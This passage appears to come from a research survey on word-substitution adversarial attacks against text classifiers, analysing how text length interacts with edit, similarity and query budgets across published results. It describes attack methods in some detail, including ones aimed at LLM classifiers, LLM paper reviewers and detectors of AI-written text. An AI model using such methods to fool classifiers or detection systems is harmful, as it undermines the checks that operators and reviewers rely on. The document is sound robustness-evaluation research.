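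The datasets differ in the share of texts covered as well as in length. The edit rates include only texts that every search flipped, which with embedding candidates were at most 17% of the MR sentences and 30% of the Yelp reviews. With WordNet candidates, these upper limits are nearly equal, at 53% and 54%. The WordNet ratio still rises from 1.7 on MR to 2.3 on Yelp, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

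The ratio may depend on how many words an attacker can edit rather than on the length of the review. In Berger and colleagues' unconstrained test on MR, the ratio was 2.2, close to those on Yelp. This fits the derivation if n counts only the editable words. A long review has more editable words, but loosening the constraints also increases their number.

Full greedy search needs many more queries on longer texts. With embedding candidates, it averaged 35 queries on MR and 810 on Yelp, which is 23 times as many. This is roughly as expected, since each step on Yelp tests 7.6 times as many words and the search takes about 3.6 times as many steps. Random order went from 12 queries to 61, a fivefold increase.

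### Published rates as word counts

Attacks usually change a smaller share of the words in long texts than in short ones. Converting that share to a word count shows how much of the difference comes from dividing by a larger total.

The hard-label attack in *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) shows the contrast between short and long reviews clearly. It first has the classifier label each sentence of a review separately. It then finds the sentences that matter most to the overall label and tries synonyms for their words, starting with parts of speech such as adjectives. Because it chooses positions carefully and restores original words after the label flips, one would expect it to benefit from longer reviews.

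The attack changed 2.1% to 3.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, depending on the classifier and the grammar check, or about five to seven words per review. In MR sentences, it changed 10% to 16% of the words, or about two or three per sentence. The IMDB reviews are almost 11 times as long as the MR sentences, but the attack made only about two or three times as many edits to them.

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found an even smaller difference between AG News and IMDB in the number of words changed. Their white-box attack represents the whole text as a vector and estimates the nearest point at which the classifier would change its label. It then replaces an influential word with the synonym that moves the vector furthest towards that point. Against two classifiers, it changed about eight words in IMDB reviews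 averaging 258 words and six or seven in news items averaging 43. It succeeded on 96% to 99% of the reviews and 86% to 87% of the news items.

Meng and Wattenhofer suggest two possible reasons why the attack succeeded less often on AG News than on IMDB. Longer texts may be easier to attack, and a classifier with more classes may be harder to fool (AG News has four classes and IMDB has two). The experiment can't separate these explanations. The attack was allowed up to 50 replacements on IMDB and 25 on AG News, but the AG News limit was looser as a share of the text, so it probably doesn't explain the lower success rate.

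TextFooler's results cover the widest range of lengths. The table converts the rates that Jin and colleagues report for two of their classifiers.

| Dataset | Average length in words | CNN, rate | CNN, words changed | BERT, rate | BERT, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 14.3% | 3 | 16.7% | 3 |
| AG News | 43 | 15.2% | 7 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Yelp | 152 | 8.3% | 13 | 13.9% | 21 |
| IMDB | 215 | 3.5% | 8 | 6.1% | 13 |
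| Fake news | 885 | 11.0% | 97 | 11.7% | 104 |

IMDB reviews are longer than Yelp reviews but needed fewer edits, so length alone can't predict the number of edits. The classifiers were also more accurate on Yelp, and Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to be harder to attack.

The fake-news articles depart further from the pattern. They are about four times as long as IMDB reviews, yet TextFooler changed eight times as many words in them to fool BERT. One explanation is that signs that an article is real or fake, such as its style, run through the whole text, which would make the classifier behave more like the averaging model. Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real.

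These word counts are average rates multiplied by average lengths, which makes them too high if the rate falls as texts get longer within a dataset. IMDB reviews vary in length by hundreds of words, so the true increase from MR to IMDB may be smaller than estimated here.

People may also find changes harder to judge in long texts. Meng and Wattenhofer asked workers to rate the similarity of two identical texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Every answer should have been 5, but the average was 4.96 for news items and only 4.13 for film reviews.

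### Length within one dataset

Comparing results across datasets doesn't isolate the effect of length, because topic, number of classes and training also differ. *DiffuseDef* (2024) avoids much of this problem by grouping IMDB reviews by length. For several defended classifiers, it reports the share of reviews in each group on which TextFooler failed.

For every classifier except one, that share fell as the reviews got longer. InfoBERT and FreeLB++, two defences that train on worst-case changes, resisted almost no attacks on reviews of more than 300 tokens (words or parts of words). According to the paper, a longer text allows more altered versions, so the attack is more likely to find one that works.

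The exception, a defence called RSMI, did worse on short reviews and better on long ones. The effect of length therefore depends on the classifier as well as the attack. Long reviews may also differ in other ways, for example by mixing praise and criticism, which would make the classifier less certain before the attack begins.

### Failures above 1,000 words

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) found what looks like the opposite effect. They ran 12 attack methods on three classifiers and six datasets and collected 1.5 million successful attacks. Five of the methods, including TextFooler, failed on inputs of more than 1,000 words.

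The most likely cause is the limit of 500 queries per text. Four of the five methods rank the words by importance before replacing any. Ranking 1,000 words by deletion takes 1,000 queries, so the attack would run out of queries before its first replacement. A left-to-right search with ten candidates per word would start making changes, but it would get through only the first 50 words in 500 queries.

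Asthana and colleagues' query limit would already matter for IMDB reviews. In this collection, TextFooler succeeded on 51% of IMDB reviews and 94% of the short SST-2 texts. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on BERT, it flipped 85% of the correctly labelled IMDB reviews and 87% of the MR sentences, so length made almost no difference. But it averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review, more than twice the limit.

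With more efficient searches, the problem would appear only in longer texts. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compares attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews of different lengths. On reviews of more than 250 words, the paper's attack was about twice as fast as TextFooler and 133 times as fast as a particle swarm search like SemPSO.

The query limit may not explain every failure. The fifth method, a genetic algorithm called IGA, had no successes on IMDB or Wikipedia comments. Wikipedia comments average 68 words, and IGA succeeded on 64% of comments in another dataset, where the average is 51 words. The 17-word difference is too small to explain the drop to zero, so the runs may have failed for a technical reason, such as a time limit.

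*CERT-ED* (2024), which presents a certified defence, counts attacks that timed out separately from attacks that failed, so unfinished runs can't make a classifier look more robust on long texts than it is.

The evidence for texts above 1,000 words is also thin. Average text length in the six datasets ranges from 14 to 231 words, so very long inputs must be rare. Asthana and colleagues plot cumulative successes against text length, and such a curve flattens when few longer texts remain, even if the success rate stays the same.

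### Words the classifier never reads

Many classifiers process only the beginning of a long text. Asthana and colleagues' IMDB classifiers process at most 128 tokens, although the average review has 231 words. Changing a word after the cut-off can't affect the label, so extra text beyond that point doesn't give an attack any more useful positions for substitutions.

When a classifier reads only the start of a long review, ranking by deletion still uses queries on every word, and random order also wastes some on words past the cut-off. A left-to-right search starts with the words the classifier reads, so it makes no unnecessary edits past the cut-off before it succeeds. If it reaches the cut-off without succeeding, it is unlikely to succeed later, and an attacker who knows the cut-off can stop there.

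A cut-off also makes the perturbation rate misleading. Suppose a classifier takes only the first 128 words of a 1,000-word review as input, and an attacker flips the label by changing ten of them. Those ten words are 1% of the review but about 8% of the input. Doubling the length of the review would halve the reported rate without making the attack easier. Meng and Wattenhofer avoided part of this problem by cutting reviews to 600 words before the attack and calculating the average length from the shortened reviews.

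*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that an attack changed 4.8% of the words in texts averaging 1,972 words, a lower share than in shorter texts but still about 95 words per text. If a classifier read only 512 tokens of such a text, 95 changed words within them would make up at least 18% of what it read.

BERT's 512-token limit can create a weakness of its own. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020), 72% of the real news articles used for training reached the limit, but only 45% of the fake ones did. The classifier learned to treat length as a sign that an article was real. Shortening real articles, without replacing any words, cut its accuracy on them to 12%. A classifier of long texts can therefore depend on features, such as length, that word substitution attacks don't test.

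### When one word is enough

The edit counts above are averages, and many short texts need only one change. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 49.2% of successful TextFooler attacks on BERT changed a single word on MR, compared with 17.0% on AG News. Multiplying these shares by the overall success rates gives the first point on each success curve, S(1), which is about 36% on MR and 11% on AG News.

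These figures depend on the attack. Xu and colleagues designed one that changes exactly one word and isn't limited to synonyms. It uses gradients to find the words in the classifier's vocabulary that flip the most labels, then tries the top 50 at every position in a text and keeps a version that is fluent and similar to the original. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of MR texts and 82.7% of AG News texts.

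In a separate test, the group tried every word in the vocabulary at every position, without checking fluency or meaning. On MR, 95% of the words could each flip at least 12.4% of the texts. This shows how sensitive BERT was to single-word changes, but not how often replacing one word with a synonym would flip a text. Texts in the study's four datasets average only 20 to 43 words, so the results can't show whether single-word attacks work on long reviews.

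An extra test by Saxena on BERT gives some evidence on longer texts. The search accepted a synonym only if that one change flipped BERT's label for the text, so each success should involve a single replacement. BERT's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 63.2% on IMDB and from 90.4% to 75% on MR. Single replacements therefore flipped about 28% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, compared with 17% of the MR sentences.

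Longer texts were more vulnerable, but by much less than their extra words would suggest. If each word had the same independent chance of having a synonym that flips the label, a success rate of 17% on 20-word sentences would imply a chance of about 0.9% per word, and a single replacement would flip 87% of 215-word reviews. The actual rate was 28%, which implies a chance of only about 0.16% per word, roughly a sixth as high. Each word seems to matter less in a long review, as in the averaging model, but there are so many more words that a successful single replacement is still more likely to exist.

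### Language models and longer inputs

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the number of words available to change. It describes attacks on large language models used as classifiers, guided by the confidence expressed in the models' own output. The attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could replace more words or try more synonyms for each. The increase was largest on AG News, which had the longest texts in the experiment. An attacker soon runs out of words to change in a short text, so a higher limit makes less difference.

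On IMDB, greedy attacks don't seem to need many more edits against newer models than against older ones. Belde and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 changed 7% of words, or about 15 words in a 215-word review. TextFooler changed a similar number against BERT, although the attacks and their constraints differ.

Models with long context windows can read a whole document, so more of its words are useful targets. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests word substitution attacks on language models that review research papers. In the sentences they altered, TextFooler changed an average of 7.6% of characters and BERT-Attack changed 13.6%. A paper with one altered sentence could have the same figure as a paper with a hundred, so these figures can't show whether the number of edits grows with document length.

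Some recent classifiers seem to resist changes to a large share of a text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text with an attack that replaces a median of 21% of the words with synonyms. The attack barely affected detectors trained on examples, which the paper attributes to their use of word choice and style. It worked better against detectors that measure how predictable each word is, because synonyms made the AI-written text less predictable.

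A longer text can also help the classifier. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses predictability, identified 72% of machine-written texts at full length but only 32% when the texts were cut to 50 words. The evidence is spread over many words, so a short sample may not contain enough of it.

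## What a budget permits: word counts, percentages, similarity limits and query limits

When Li and colleagues compared defences, they capped the share of changed words, the number of candidates per word and the number of queries, and they set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts. Text length affects the strictness of each limit differently, so the same limits can constrain attacks much more on some texts than on others.

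### Word counts and percentages

For a text of n words, a percentage budget ρ allows this many edits:

k = ρ × n, rounded down

Li and colleagues cap edits at 30% of the words on AG News, which allows 13 edits in an average news item of 44 words. Their 10% cap on IMDB allows more edits, 20 in an average review of 208 words, because the reviews are longer.

Meng and Wattenhofer set their budgets as word counts instead, and their texts had slightly different average lengths.

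| Budget | AG News, words | AG News, share | IMDB, words | IMDB, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 13 | 30% | 20 | 10% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | 25 | 58% | 50 | 19% |

Both groups let the attacker change more words in IMDB reviews but a larger share of the text in AG News items, so which dataset had the looser budget depends on whether the budget is measured in words or as a percentage.

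Text lengths also vary widely within a dataset. A 10% cap allows 5 edits in a 50-word review and 60 in a 600-word one. A cap of 50 words lets the attacker replace every word of the shorter review but only one word in twelve of the longer one.

An edit budget also limits how far a left-to-right search gets through a document. Because the search accepts small gains, it may use a budget of 20 edits on roughly the first 20 words it can change and never reach most of a 208-word review. Small budgets therefore probably hurt it more than they hurt a ranked search, which can make its edits anywhere.

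### How many texts are within reach

If every word has T candidates, the number of texts within k edits of an n-word original is:

N = Σ C(n, j) × T^j, for j from 0 to k

For each j, there are C(n, j) ways to choose which j words to change and T^j ways to replace them. The j = 0 term counts the original text. With no budget, k equals n and the sum is (T + 1)^n, which is the number of altered versions given earlier plus one for the original.

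The table uses Li and colleagues' candidate limit, T = 50, and adds a middle case in which the long review has the same edit count as the short text.

| Text | Edits allowed | Texts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 44-word news item, 30% | 13 | 6.4 × 10^32 |
| 208-word review, same number of edits | 13 | 1.8 × 10^42 |
| 208-word review, 10% | 20 | 3.5 × 10^61 |

The extra length alone multiplies the number of texts by about three billion. The seven extra edits have a larger effect, multiplying it by about another 10^19.

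Li and colleagues suggest that BERT was less robust on IMDB than on AG News because longer texts give attackers more versions to search. The calculation also gives a larger search space for longer texts. But the edit cap rose with text length, so their comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the cap.

The number of reachable texts is also a poor predictor of what a greedy search will find. A larger set may contain a better attack, but the search tries only a tiny fraction of it. Li and colleagues capped queries at 50 per word of text, or 2,200 for the news item and 10,400 for the review. The totals given above for reachable texts are upper limits, because many words have fewer than 50 candidates and the similarity limit removes some of those.

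### Rounding in short texts

Rounding barely matters in a long review, but it can determine whether an attack on a short text is possible. Here is what two percentage budgets allow in an eight-word text.

| Budget | Exact value | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In an eight-word text, a 10% limit comes to 0.8 words. If the attacker rounds down, no edit is possible and any classifier looks perfectly robust on that text. Rounding up allows one edit, but that changes 12.5% of the words, which is over the limit. At 30%, rounding up allows three edits, or 37.5% of the words.

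The code in TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* rounds up, so the caps for the average news item and review are 14 and 21 edits instead of 13 and 20. Li and colleagues built their attacks on TextAttack, so they probably used the higher caps.

TextAttack also has a constraint that always allows a minimum number of edits, whatever the percentage limit, because a percentage may make little sense for very short texts. In the documentation's example, a 20-word text has a 10% cap and a minimum of four, so the attacker may change four words, or 20% of the text.

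Liang and colleagues sampled only SST-2 sentences of more than ten tokens, because shorter ones were unsuitable for an attack within their limit on changed words. Their SST-2 success rates therefore don't cover the shortest sentences.

### A comparison that depends on the budget

Suppose a researcher attacks five 20-word reviews and five 200-word reviews, using the same search against the same classifier, and records how many edits each review needs.

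| Reviews | Edits needed to flip the label |
|---|---|
| 20 words | 1, 2, 2, 4, never flips |
| 200 words | 3, 5, 8, 15, 40 |

The success rate for each group depends on the budget.

| Budget | 20-word reviews flipped | 200-word reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 60% | 0% |
| 5 words | 80% | 40% |
| 15 words | 80% | 80% |
| 5% of words | 20% | 60% |
| 10% of words | 60% | 80% |
| 20% of words | 80% | 100% |

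The short reviews look twice as vulnerable as the long ones when the budget is five words, but the long reviews look more vulnerable when the budget is 10%, which allows two changed words in a short review and 20 in a long one. The attack is the same in both cases, and only the point at which the researcher counts it as a failure differs.

The reversal holds across a range of budgets. The short reviews appear more vulnerable at every word budget from one to 14, while the long reviews appear more vulnerable at every percentage budget of 1.5% or more.

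A word-count budget would treat short and long reviews alike if both needed the same number of edits, and a percentage budget would do so if the number of edits needed grew in proportion to length. In the experiments described earlier, longer reviews usually needed more edits, but the number grew more slowly than the length. For texts like these, a word-count budget therefore makes long reviews look more robust than short ones, and a percentage budget makes them look less robust.

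### Similarity limits

Many attacks also require the altered text x′ to stay close to the original x:

Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim is usually the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from a sentence encoder, and ε is the threshold. As *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out, replacing one word affects this score less as the text gets longer.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the encoder represents a text by the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An attacker replaces K of the n words. Each replacement has a cosine similarity of c with the word it replaces and is at right angles to all the others. Then:

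similarity = 1 − (1 − c) × K/n

In this model, a similarity threshold on the whole text works like a percentage budget, though real encoders are more complicated. If c is 0.7 and ε is 0.95, the attacker can change up to a sixth of the words in a text of any length.

| Under the model, with c = 0.7 | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text similarity after one edit | 0.985 | 0.9985 |
| Edits allowed by a whole-text threshold of 0.95 | 3 | 33 |
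| Similarity of a 15-word window after one edit | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Edits allowed in one window at the same threshold | 2 | 2 |

In the 200-word text, the whole-text check would accept any single replacement, because even a word whose vector pointed in the opposite direction (c = −1) would leave the similarity at 0.99. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the dependence on length. In one test by Morris and colleagues, raters agreed on average that altered passages kept their meaning at a threshold of 0.98. In the model, this threshold allows one edit in a 20-word text but 13 in a 200-word text.

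Published similarity scores follow the same pattern. Across five classification datasets and three classifiers, Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity. Guo and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.85 for MR sentences with about three changed words, and 0.97 for IMDB reviews with about nine. Liang and colleagues compared six attacks on Yelp and found similarities between 99.3% and 99.5% for all of them, although some changed more than three times as many words as others.

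Some attacks compare the original and altered text only within a window around the changed word, so an edit is tested as strictly in a long text as in a short one. In TextAttack's version of TextFooler, the window is 15 words. A long text can still take more edits in total. If the similarity limit allows two changes per window, an attacker could make roughly 26 in a 200-word review by spreading them out.

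Even that restriction disappears if the attack compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, as TextAttack's TextFooler does. Earlier edits appear in both versions, so the check applies only to the latest replacement and doesn't limit the total number. Jin and colleagues' paper is ambiguous about which comparison to use, because its text describes a comparison with the original while its pseudocode uses the text as altered so far.

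TextAttack's version of TextBugger, by contrast, requires a similarity of 0.8 and sets no window, so TextAttack encodes the full text and by default compares the new version with the original. This does limit the total number of changes, but longer documents allow more of them. Two attacks that both use a sentence similarity constraint can therefore restrict different things.

Checking similarity only within a window also has drawbacks. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* encodes the entire input because the encoders it uses were trained on full inputs, not fragments. TextAttack's TextFooler also skips the check for texts shorter than the window and gives them a similarity of 1, so a 14-word review has no sentence-level limit but a 16-word review does.

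Chiang and Lee measured similarity for individual replacements by comparing either whole sentences or 15-word windows. Similarity was much higher for whole sentences. No threshold reliably separated valid replacements from invalid ones with either method, so using a window makes the check less dependent on length, but the check is still not a good test of meaning.

The threshold also depends on the formula. TextFooler's original code subtracts the angle between the two vectors, in radians, from 1 and requires a result of at least 0.5. TextAttack's developers concluded that the code should have divided the angle by π first. Their version does this and raises the threshold to 0.841, which allows the same maximum angle, about 29 degrees. Li and colleagues adopted 0.84 but describe it as a cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to about 33 degrees, so if they applied it that way, their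 limit was slightly looser than TextFooler's.

### Query limits

A query limit stops an attack after a fixed number of requests to the classifier. It can represent the cost of a paid service or the risk that the service's operator notices a stream of similar texts. Searches use their queries differently, so the same limit can stop one search before it makes any edits and barely affect another.

Ranking the words in a 200-word review by deleting each one in turn takes 200 queries, so an attack limited to 100 queries runs out halfway through the ranking, before its first edit. The table assumes ten candidates per word and doesn't count the query on the original text.

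| Search | Queries to make the first edit, 20 words | Queries to make the first edit, 200 words | Most edits in 100 queries, 20 words | Most edits in 100 queries, 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ranked by deletion | 30 | 210 | 8 | 0 |
| Full greedy | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The left-to-right search is the only one of the three that can edit the long review within this limit, but it reaches only the first ten words, or 5% of the review. With 50 candidates per word, it would reach only two words. A query limit therefore also limits the number of edits, even if the paper sets no cap on changed words.

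A high query limit may have almost no effect. Li and colleagues' cap of 50 queries per word is nearly enough to test every candidate at every position. On the average IMDB review, a ranked search that makes all 20 permitted edits and tests candidates only for the words it changes needs 208 queries for the ranking and 1,000 for the candidates. The cap for a review of that length is 10,400. TextFooler averaged 488 queries per review against undefended BERT. The highest average for any combination of attack and defence on IMDB was 2,372, less than a quarter of the cap, so the limit probably changed the outcome of very few of these attacks.

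### PivotAttack and a fixed limit of 100 queries

Liang and colleagues designed PivotAttack, a hard-label attack, for a much tighter limit. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keep the label stable as long as they remain in place.

PivotAttack tests a possible pivot set by keeping its words, masking others at random and checking how often the label stays the same. It adds one word at a time until it estimates that the label would stay the same at least 85% of the time. In the paper's example from MR, keeping "great" alone doesn't reach this threshold, but keeping both "great" and "character" does. An algorithm for choosing among uncertain options directs queries to the sets that still need testing. The search for a pivot set can use up to 80% of the queries. The attack then replaces the pivot words with near neighbours from a word embedding.

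With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack did far better on short reviews than on long ones.

| Target classifier | MR, 18 words on average | Yelp, 133 words on average |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50.6% | 16.8% |
| BERT | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemma 3, not trained for the task | 62.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5, not trained for the task | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 32.1% | 3.9% |

The limit comes to more than five queries per word on MR and less than one on Yelp, which probably explains much of the gap. It can't be the only cause, because PivotAttack flipped 39.7% of BERT's labels on Yahoo questions, which average 151 words. The Yahoo task has ten classes, and BERT's accuracy on it was 79.1%, compared with 96.5% on Yelp, so many of BERT's correct predictions on Yahoo may have been close to another class.

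PivotAttack's successful attacks on BERT, limited to 100 queries each, changed about one word per text on both MR and Yelp. TextFooler, with no such limit, changed about 21 words in an average Yelp review. PivotAttack's figure is low partly because it chose words well, and partly because it covers only the reviews the attack could flip within 100 queries.

Choosing the words well made only a modest difference. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with randomly chosen words, the attack's success rate against the LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

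PivotAttack also ties its edit limit to the queries it has left. The largest share of words it may change is:

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm / L)

Here h_base is 10%, B_rm is the number of remaining queries, L is the text length, and h_max is an upper limit. With 20 queries left, the second term is 25% for a 133-word Yelp review. For an 18-word sentence it is 121%, so only h_max restricts the attack. The permitted share is therefore larger for short texts and shrinks as the attack uses up its queries. With the limit fixed at 10%, the success rate against the LSTM fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on MR.

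### LBA and limits that grow with length

Guo and colleagues allowed more queries on datasets with longer texts, based on the average number TextFooler needed on each dataset. They allowed their LBA attack 50, 100 or 150 queries per text on MR and 200, 400 or 600 on Yelp. The attack's success against BERT did not fall as texts got longer.

| Attack and query limit | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack, 100 queries on both | 47.5% | 9.7% |
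| LBA, 50 on MR and 200 on Yelp | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| LBA, 150 on MR and 600 on Yelp | 94.6% | 99.6% |

These figures don't show that LBA is the better attack. Like many hard-label attacks, it first flips the label with random replacements and then reduces the changes. All the hard-label attacks in Guo and colleagues' comparison share this random start, so they have the same success rate. The paper states no cap on the share of changed words. With the smallest query limits, LBA's final texts still had 14% of their words changed on MR and 8% on Yelp.

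A query limit alone doesn't define the budget. Both papers also report results for TextHoaxer against BERT on MR with 100 queries. Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 37.0% with 4.9% of the words changed, while Guo and colleagues report 93.6% with 16.9% changed. The classifiers and samples weren't identical, but the gap is most likely because only one comparison limited the number of changed words.

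Guo and colleagues also ran TextFooler under the same limits, and its results show how a query limit affects a ranked greedy search.

| Dataset | Smallest limit | Success | Middle limit | Success | Largest limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 100 | 51.9% | 150 | 73.2% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 200 | 36.2% | 300 | 55.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 400 | 63.0% | 600 | 80.1% |
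| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 700 | 66.0% | 1,000 | 75.0% |

Tripling the query limit on MR made the success rate more than five times as high. Under the smallest limit of 50 queries, ranking the words in a 20-word sentence takes about 20 and leaves 30 for replacements, but a single word can have up to 50 candidates. On IMDB, where the smallest limit is 400, ranking 215 words leaves 185 queries. The smallest limit was therefore more restrictive for the short texts, even though it allowed them more queries per word.

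As the limit rose, the average share of words that TextFooler changed in IMDB reviews also rose, from 3.1% to 5.4%, because the average then included reviews that needed more edits.

Raising the query limit for longer texts doesn't guarantee equal success on short and long texts. With 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp, the random start succeeded against Llama 2 on 89.6% of MR sentences but only 63.1% of Yelp reviews. Against a small version of GPT-4o, it succeeded on 71.7% of MR sentences and 50.7% of Yelp reviews. Against BERT, its success rate was higher on Yelp than on MR.

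Guo and colleagues set one query limit per dataset, regardless of review length. The smallest IMDB limit is 400 queries, so ranking the words in a 100-word review leaves 300 queries for replacements, while ranking those in a 400-word review leaves none. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a limit that grows with the length of the text.

Even a query limit set per word favours some searches over others. As documents get longer, the limit grows as fast as the number of queries needed to rank words by deletion, but more slowly than the number the full greedy search needs. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, the full greedy search averaged 35 queries on MR and 810 on Yelp. A limit of five queries per word would allow 100 on an average MR sentence, almost three times the search's average there, but only 760 on an average Yelp review, which is below its average.

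## Choosing and reporting a budget

A researcher can justify a budget as the most change that leaves the meaning intact for readers, the most change a real attacker could make, or the amount of change that best shows which of two classifiers is more robust. These three criteria can give very different budgets.

### What readers accept

Lei and colleagues showed five people 60 texts, half of them altered by an attack that could replace up to 20% of the words and rephrase whole sentences. By majority vote, the raters gave the correct label to 50% of the altered news articles, 80% of the altered emails and 100% of the altered Yelp reviews. The paper reports similar performance on the originals, so the raters probably couldn't tell real news from fake even in unaltered articles. If the three datasets supplied equal numbers of texts, each percentage is based on only ten altered texts. Because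 the attack also rephrased sentences, the results don't show how many single-word changes readers would accept.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by replacing individual words in IMDB reviews while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's new prediction after each change, and the interface highlighted the most influential words. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. Other people rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results from 1 to 5, with three or four ratings per text.

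| Attack | Reviews flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Words changed | Drop in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 0.67 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | −0.16 |
| BAE (masked language model) | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 0.20 |
| SememePSO (particle swarm) | 100% | 82% | 5.4% | 0.17 |

The last two columns cover only flipped reviews that kept their sentiment. TextFooler changed the most words in them but also preserved sentiment most often. BAE changed less than half as many words and preserved sentiment less often. People preserved it least often, perhaps because the highlighting drew them to the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion.

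Across all attacks, naturalness ratings fell as the share of changed words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. The share of changed words therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in naturalness. A cap on edits would remove some awkward texts but leave many.

One of the reviews shows why length might matter. The reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest was just as scathing. In a one-sentence review, the same replacement could have reversed the meaning.

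Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, tested whether annotators accepted altered texts at several levels of change. For each level and each type of replacement, three annotators judged 50 texts that had fooled a classifier, voting on whether the original label still applied and whether the parts that determined it had kept their meaning.

| Words changed | Synonyms | Masked language model | Inflections |
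|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% | 98% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 98% |

Even with only 5% of the words changed, the annotators rejected more than half of the texts with synonyms. Lowering the budget from 30% to 5% helped, but it didn't make most of these texts acceptable. With inflections, they accepted nearly everything at every level. The source of the candidates therefore made far more difference than the number of edits. (With 50 texts per figure, the gap between 44% and 32% could be due to chance, but the gap between 44% and 20% probably isn't.)

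These figures may understate how often a replacement preserves meaning, because the annotators saw only texts that had fooled a classifier. A good classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes, so texts with altered meaning are probably more common among successful attacks than in a random sample of replacements.

Chen and colleagues didn't separate the results by text length. The volunteer test by Guo and colleagues gives some evidence on the effect of length, because it covered IMDB reviews as well as the shorter MR sentences. The volunteers saw 50 reviews from each attack on each dataset. The table compares how often they chose the original label with the average share of words each attack changed.

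| Attack | MR, words changed | MR, original label | IMDB, words changed | IMDB, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 27.2% | 62.8% | 19.9% | 64.4% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 67.5% | 10.9% | 86.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 70.4% | 3.9% | 90.6% |

LBA on MR and HQA-Attack on IMDB changed similar shares of the words, about two or three words in a one-sentence MR review and about 30 in a full IMDB review. But the volunteers chose the original label for 70% of the short reviews and 88% of the long ones. Readers seem able to recover a long review's overall opinion from the unchanged words.

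The comparison involves different attacks, and the paper gives no human accuracy for the unaltered reviews. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences and 93.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly, so a difference in difficulty between the two datasets probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

Despite HLA's result, changing 20% of a long review doesn't necessarily hide its opinion from readers. In a separate test with a lower query limit, LeapAttack also changed 19.9% of the words in IMDB reviews, and GPT-4o still chose the original label for 89% of the reviews. HLA changed 22.9% of the words in that test, and GPT-4o chose the original label for 61%. The choice of replacements again seems to matter more than a small difference in their number.

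These results favour a percentage budget over a fixed word count for preserving the label. However, no percentage is safe for every candidate set, and a reader can recognise a review's sentiment but still judge that its details have changed.

None of these studies varied length and edit count independently. Morris and colleagues tightened similarity thresholds to match human judgement, but that controls the quality of replacements more than their number. A direct test would take reviews of several lengths and replace 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 words in each, using the same candidate set throughout. It would include texts that don't fool the classifier, and each reader would see only one version of a review. This would show whether acceptance depends mainly on the number of changes or on their share of the text.

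### Attackers who don't need to hide their changes

Some attackers have little reason to make their changes hard to notice. A spammer needs people to understand the offer, and someone evading a hate-speech filter may not care whether the wording looks odd. A budget that keeps a text natural could allow far fewer edits than these attackers would make.

Chen and colleagues also argue that robustness tests should include visible changes. They give the example of a film review with the typos "chancs" and "takke", which readers will notice but can still understand, and which resemble mistakes ordinary users make. When 80% of the words in a text had sound-alike misspellings, annotators still judged 98% of the texts valid. Misspellings aren't word substitutions, but the result shows that a text can contain many noticeable changes and still be readable.

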